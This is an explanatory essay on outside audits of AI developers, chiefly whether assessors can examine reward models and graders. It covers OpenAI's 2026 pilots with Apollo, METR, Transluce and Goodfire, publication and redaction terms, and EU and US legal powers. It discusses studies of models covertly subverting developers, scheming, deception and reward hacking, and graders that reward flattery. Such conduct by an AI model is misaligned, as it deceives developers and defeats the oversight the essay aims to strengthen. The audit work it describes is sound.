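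Evaluators had a practical reason to want this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model. The argument extends to reward models, which are used long before a product's release.

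OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November.

| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI says it will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers |
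| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, recorded attempts at training and test tasks, monitoring records |
| Transluce (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internals, which Goodfire studies with its own software |

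None of these descriptions says whether the assessors may examine a reward model or grader. OpenAI's general description, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes source code, which could cover the programs that check answers and the rules for combining scores. METR's records might include each attempt's score. If so, METR could fit a rubric to the scores, as OpenAI's researchers did in their own study, and learn a good deal about the grader without running it.

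Transluce has the clearest way to find out how much access OpenAI will allow. It can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A request for a grader would suit Transluce's subject well, because assessors can recognise reward hacking more easily when they can see the score. If OpenAI refused, outsiders would still learn something new from the published record.

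### How far this is from an employee's access

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Critics who spoke to NPR agreed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages.

Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

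This restriction would matter a great deal in an audit of a reward model. In the flattery test, the person who could explain the result might be a contractor manager who once told labellers to be "supportive", and nobody would think to put that manager on a list of approved safety researchers. An employee investigating the same problem could find the manager in an afternoon by searching Slack for "sycophancy".

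Mowshowitz's overall view of the programme is reasonable. He thinks the four assessors are good choices and the investigations are valuable, and he notes that OpenAI started them voluntarily, but he concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published terms for its programme with Accenture that are as detailed as Transluce's. Outsiders have still learned about the company from evaluators. NPR mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic's use of AI has sped up its model development. The report prompted calls for new regulation.

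### What assessors may publish

In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, says that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

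OpenAI had held such control for some time. Readers can compare the contract excerpts it published in November 2025 with the terms Transluce accepted a year later.

| | OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts and accompanying post | Transluce's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Offered to every assessor, though some decline | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Staff approval | Not mentioned | OpenAI approves each person |
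| Publication | Needs OpenAI's written approval | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Internal-only models | Outputs stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise | No published results |
| The terms themselves | Confidential | Public |
| Appeal | Not mentioned | OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The 2025 terms gave OpenAI a veto over publication, but OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular that came out after its review. This is weak evidence that the company used its power with restraint, because a blocked report wouldn't be on the list, and the assessor couldn't have told anyone about the terms that blocked it.

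Publishing the terms is therefore probably the most important improvement. Readers of Transluce's report will know who chose the staff, who paid for the computing and which requests OpenAI turned down. Apollo Research negotiated similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" and describes as an essential part of its pilot.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

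Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. (OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, a term also used for the unrelated signed statements that hardware enclaves produce.) If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

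Companies have a fair reason to want this rule, since employees can be wrong or out of date. But the rule makes access to the grader more valuable. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that one reward signal favoured a warm tone. An assessor with access to that grader could run a few hundred pairs of answers through it and publish the result as an independent finding. An assessor without access would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark and, if it declined, could report only that it had declined.

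The rule on internal-only models would be an even bigger obstacle. Transluce will examine at least one such model but can publish results only for released ones. If the rule covers reward models, which companies never release, an assessor could publish nothing from the flattery test. The rule makes some sense for an unreleased chatbot, because the public can wait for the results until its release. For a reward model, the rule would need an exception that lets assessors publish findings once the company releases a product trained with that model.

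Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. This is better than leaving the final decision to the managers whose work is under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure. In the trial data schemes, by comparison, people outside the company often decide who gets access.

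METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes another arrangement. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each product launch. That schedule would suit reward models, since a company may replace several between launches.

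### "One part of one model's training"

The first public dispute began within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Meinke, now Apollo's head of research, complained in a social media post that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as Apollo's whole assignment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reply from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued.

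The two statements may be less contradictory than they sound. Chen referred to initial access, and OpenAI had always planned Apollo's work in two stages, so the company may have meant to widen the scope later. But Meinke wrote about the full scope. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI narrowed its offer or the two sides understood a vague offer differently.

A scope that narrow would make most of Apollo's task impossible. Only one of the four claims is about training. The others concern how models behave in tests, how they behave when OpenAI's staff use them, and whether anyone would detect reasoning about subversion. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was insufficient to assess these claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said before this dispute that the pilot's terms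 fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

A narrow scope may sometimes help an audit of a reward model. An assessor who could examine every grader in one stage of training, with its rubric and preference data, might learn more about flattery than one who briefly reviewed the whole company. But if the company picks the stage, it may leave out the one where the fault began. For example, an audit of only OpenAI's main preference model could have missed the source of the goblins.

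The dispute also shows one benefit of the 2026 terms, which gave Apollo the right to explain the conditions of its work in public. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts treated those conditions as confidential, so readers might have learned about the narrower scope only from a cautious sentence in the final report, or not at all. OpenAI and Apollo were still negotiating in early December.

### What the law can compel

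So far, all of this access depends on the company's consent. The European Commission has the strongest legal power over AI developers, and has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The act gives the Commission two powers that might give it access to a reward model.

The EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a model trained by reinforcement learning, a full answer would have to describe the graders. A company might instead write that it optimises for helpful and accurate answers, but that is true of almost every chatbot, and an auditor could learn nothing from it about flattery. The Commission can ask for more information if it needs it to assess compliance.

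The Commission's other tool is an evaluation, which it can use if the documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This is the closest thing in the act to controlled access for vetted researchers. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

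The power to evaluate applies to the general-purpose model, and a reward model is normally a separate model that the company never puts on the market. A company could therefore argue that the power doesn't cover its reward model, while the Commission could answer that it needs the reward model to understand the product. The wording doesn't clearly settle this. The question would hardly arise for DeepSeek's harder tasks, where the policy model is also the grader, so the Commission would need only the rubrics in addition to access to the model.

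The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks. It allows exceptions, such as when a company searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Its list of what evaluators should receive includes relevant training data and past test results. Preference data could count as relevant training data, but the list doesn't mention reward models. The code also names risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. A reward model that rewarded deception would fall under these risks more easily than one that rewarded flattery, which an evaluator would have to tie to manipulation.

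California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and say how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks. They don't have to hire an auditor or give one any specific access, so a company could comply without giving any outsider access to a reward model. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, but not an employee who tells an embedded assessor about a faulty reward model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

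Under a White House accord, leading AI companies are to engage auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI says its four assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. None of the published descriptions of those assessments includes access to a reward model. If OpenAI is right, a company can therefore satisfy the accord without promising anyone such access.

No rule discussed here gives an ordinary researcher a right to query a company's reward model. The EU could probably obtain a description of one and might be able to have experts test it. A short addition to the EU's lists, such as "the models and rules that supplied the reward in training", would be enough to create a clear right.

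### Who counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. A common format helps readers compare assessments. For a reward model, each report should list the graders in the training run and mark which ones the assessor could test.

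*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead readers if the report is selective or obscure, and that companies have strong incentives to influence reports about themselves. It recommends that reports describe the context of an audit, including who the auditors are and what expertise they have.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions. It describes its principles as a minimal starting point and borrows many of them from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

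A companion piece, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), sets out the four claims that Apollo later examined at OpenAI. The first is that training did not incentivise subversion. An evaluator can falsify this claim by finding one grader that scored subversive behaviour higher than honest behaviour. Verifying it is much harder, because the evaluator has to know that the company disclosed every grader. Apollo's approach therefore works best if the company provides a complete list of graders, with a record made during training that an outsider can check.

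Brundage and colleagues define four AI assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how confident an audit can make its readers. The levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company. The OpenAI pilots seem closest to the lowest level, since they last weeks or months and OpenAI chooses much of the evidence. In the replay check described earlier, an auditor at the lowest level might accept the company's word that it had supplied the right reward model. An auditor at the highest level would have to rule out a substitution, which no published method can yet do reliably.

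Standards like these can't settle whom to trust. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned on AI risk. The Study 329 team faced a similar objection because its members had worked for people suing GSK. The best reply is also similar. When evaluators publish their prompts, scores and code, suspicious readers can check the evidence, so the evaluators' backgrounds matter less than they would if the evidence were secret.

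Money is a more ordinary problem. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may still produce excellent research, since few outsiders have been able to study a closed model's internals as Goodfire will. But readers shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

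Transluce avoided direct payment, though it still depends on OpenAI for computing and for permission to return. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period usually requires an assessor to wait before taking a job with the company. If the rule also covered rivals, it would be especially useful for reward models, because it would stop a rival from hiring someone who had just memorised a rubric.

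Government evaluators also face pressure. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company could reasonably worry about who would see its graders, and the public could worry about who would edit the findings. Using several evaluators with different funders would probably protect an audit better than searching for one that everyone trusts.

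### What a company may fairly black out

A company has a good case for redacting a rubric's wording and weights, and any exact phrase that still fools a grader it uses, because readers can usually judge an audit without them. Its case is weaker for redacting the methods and the number of tests, and weakest for redacting the main result.

Cases are difficult when a real secret is also the evidence. Suppose a company trains a chatbot with five equally weighted graders, and an assessor runs the flattery test on each. Four score correction higher than flattery, by an average of 0.5 points. The fifth, which the company has never publicly mentioned, scores flattery higher by 3.0 points. The company asks the assessor to remove the fifth result because it would reveal that the grader exists.

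The published report would then contain four accurate, reassuring numbers, but the redaction would reverse the conclusion. If the starting model flatters 30% of the time and β is 2, a reader who applied the formula for the trained policy to the four published numbers would predict that training reduced flattery to about 14%. With all five graders, the combined gap is 0.2 in favour of flattery, and the same formula gives a rise to about 39%.

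A note saying "one result removed" would warn readers without telling them which way the missing result pointed. The assessor could do better by publishing only the combined gap of 0.2, which would answer the question about flattery without revealing any individual grader's result. The assessor would have to withhold the other four results, because readers could use them to work out the fifth by subtraction.

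Some findings can't be explained properly without revealing a secret. For example, an assessor who finds that a rubric gave too little weight to accuracy can't explain the fault properly without disclosing the weight. The company could let a second, independent assessor read the full report under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether the withheld evidence supports the conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the second assessor, but that person would have no stake in the original findings and no product to sell.

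California's law offers a good minimum rule for redactions. Developers may remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The same rule would work for an assessor's report on a reward model. If the flattery reappeared in a later product, a regulator or court could check the unredacted version to see whether the company had hidden a rubric weight or a warning.
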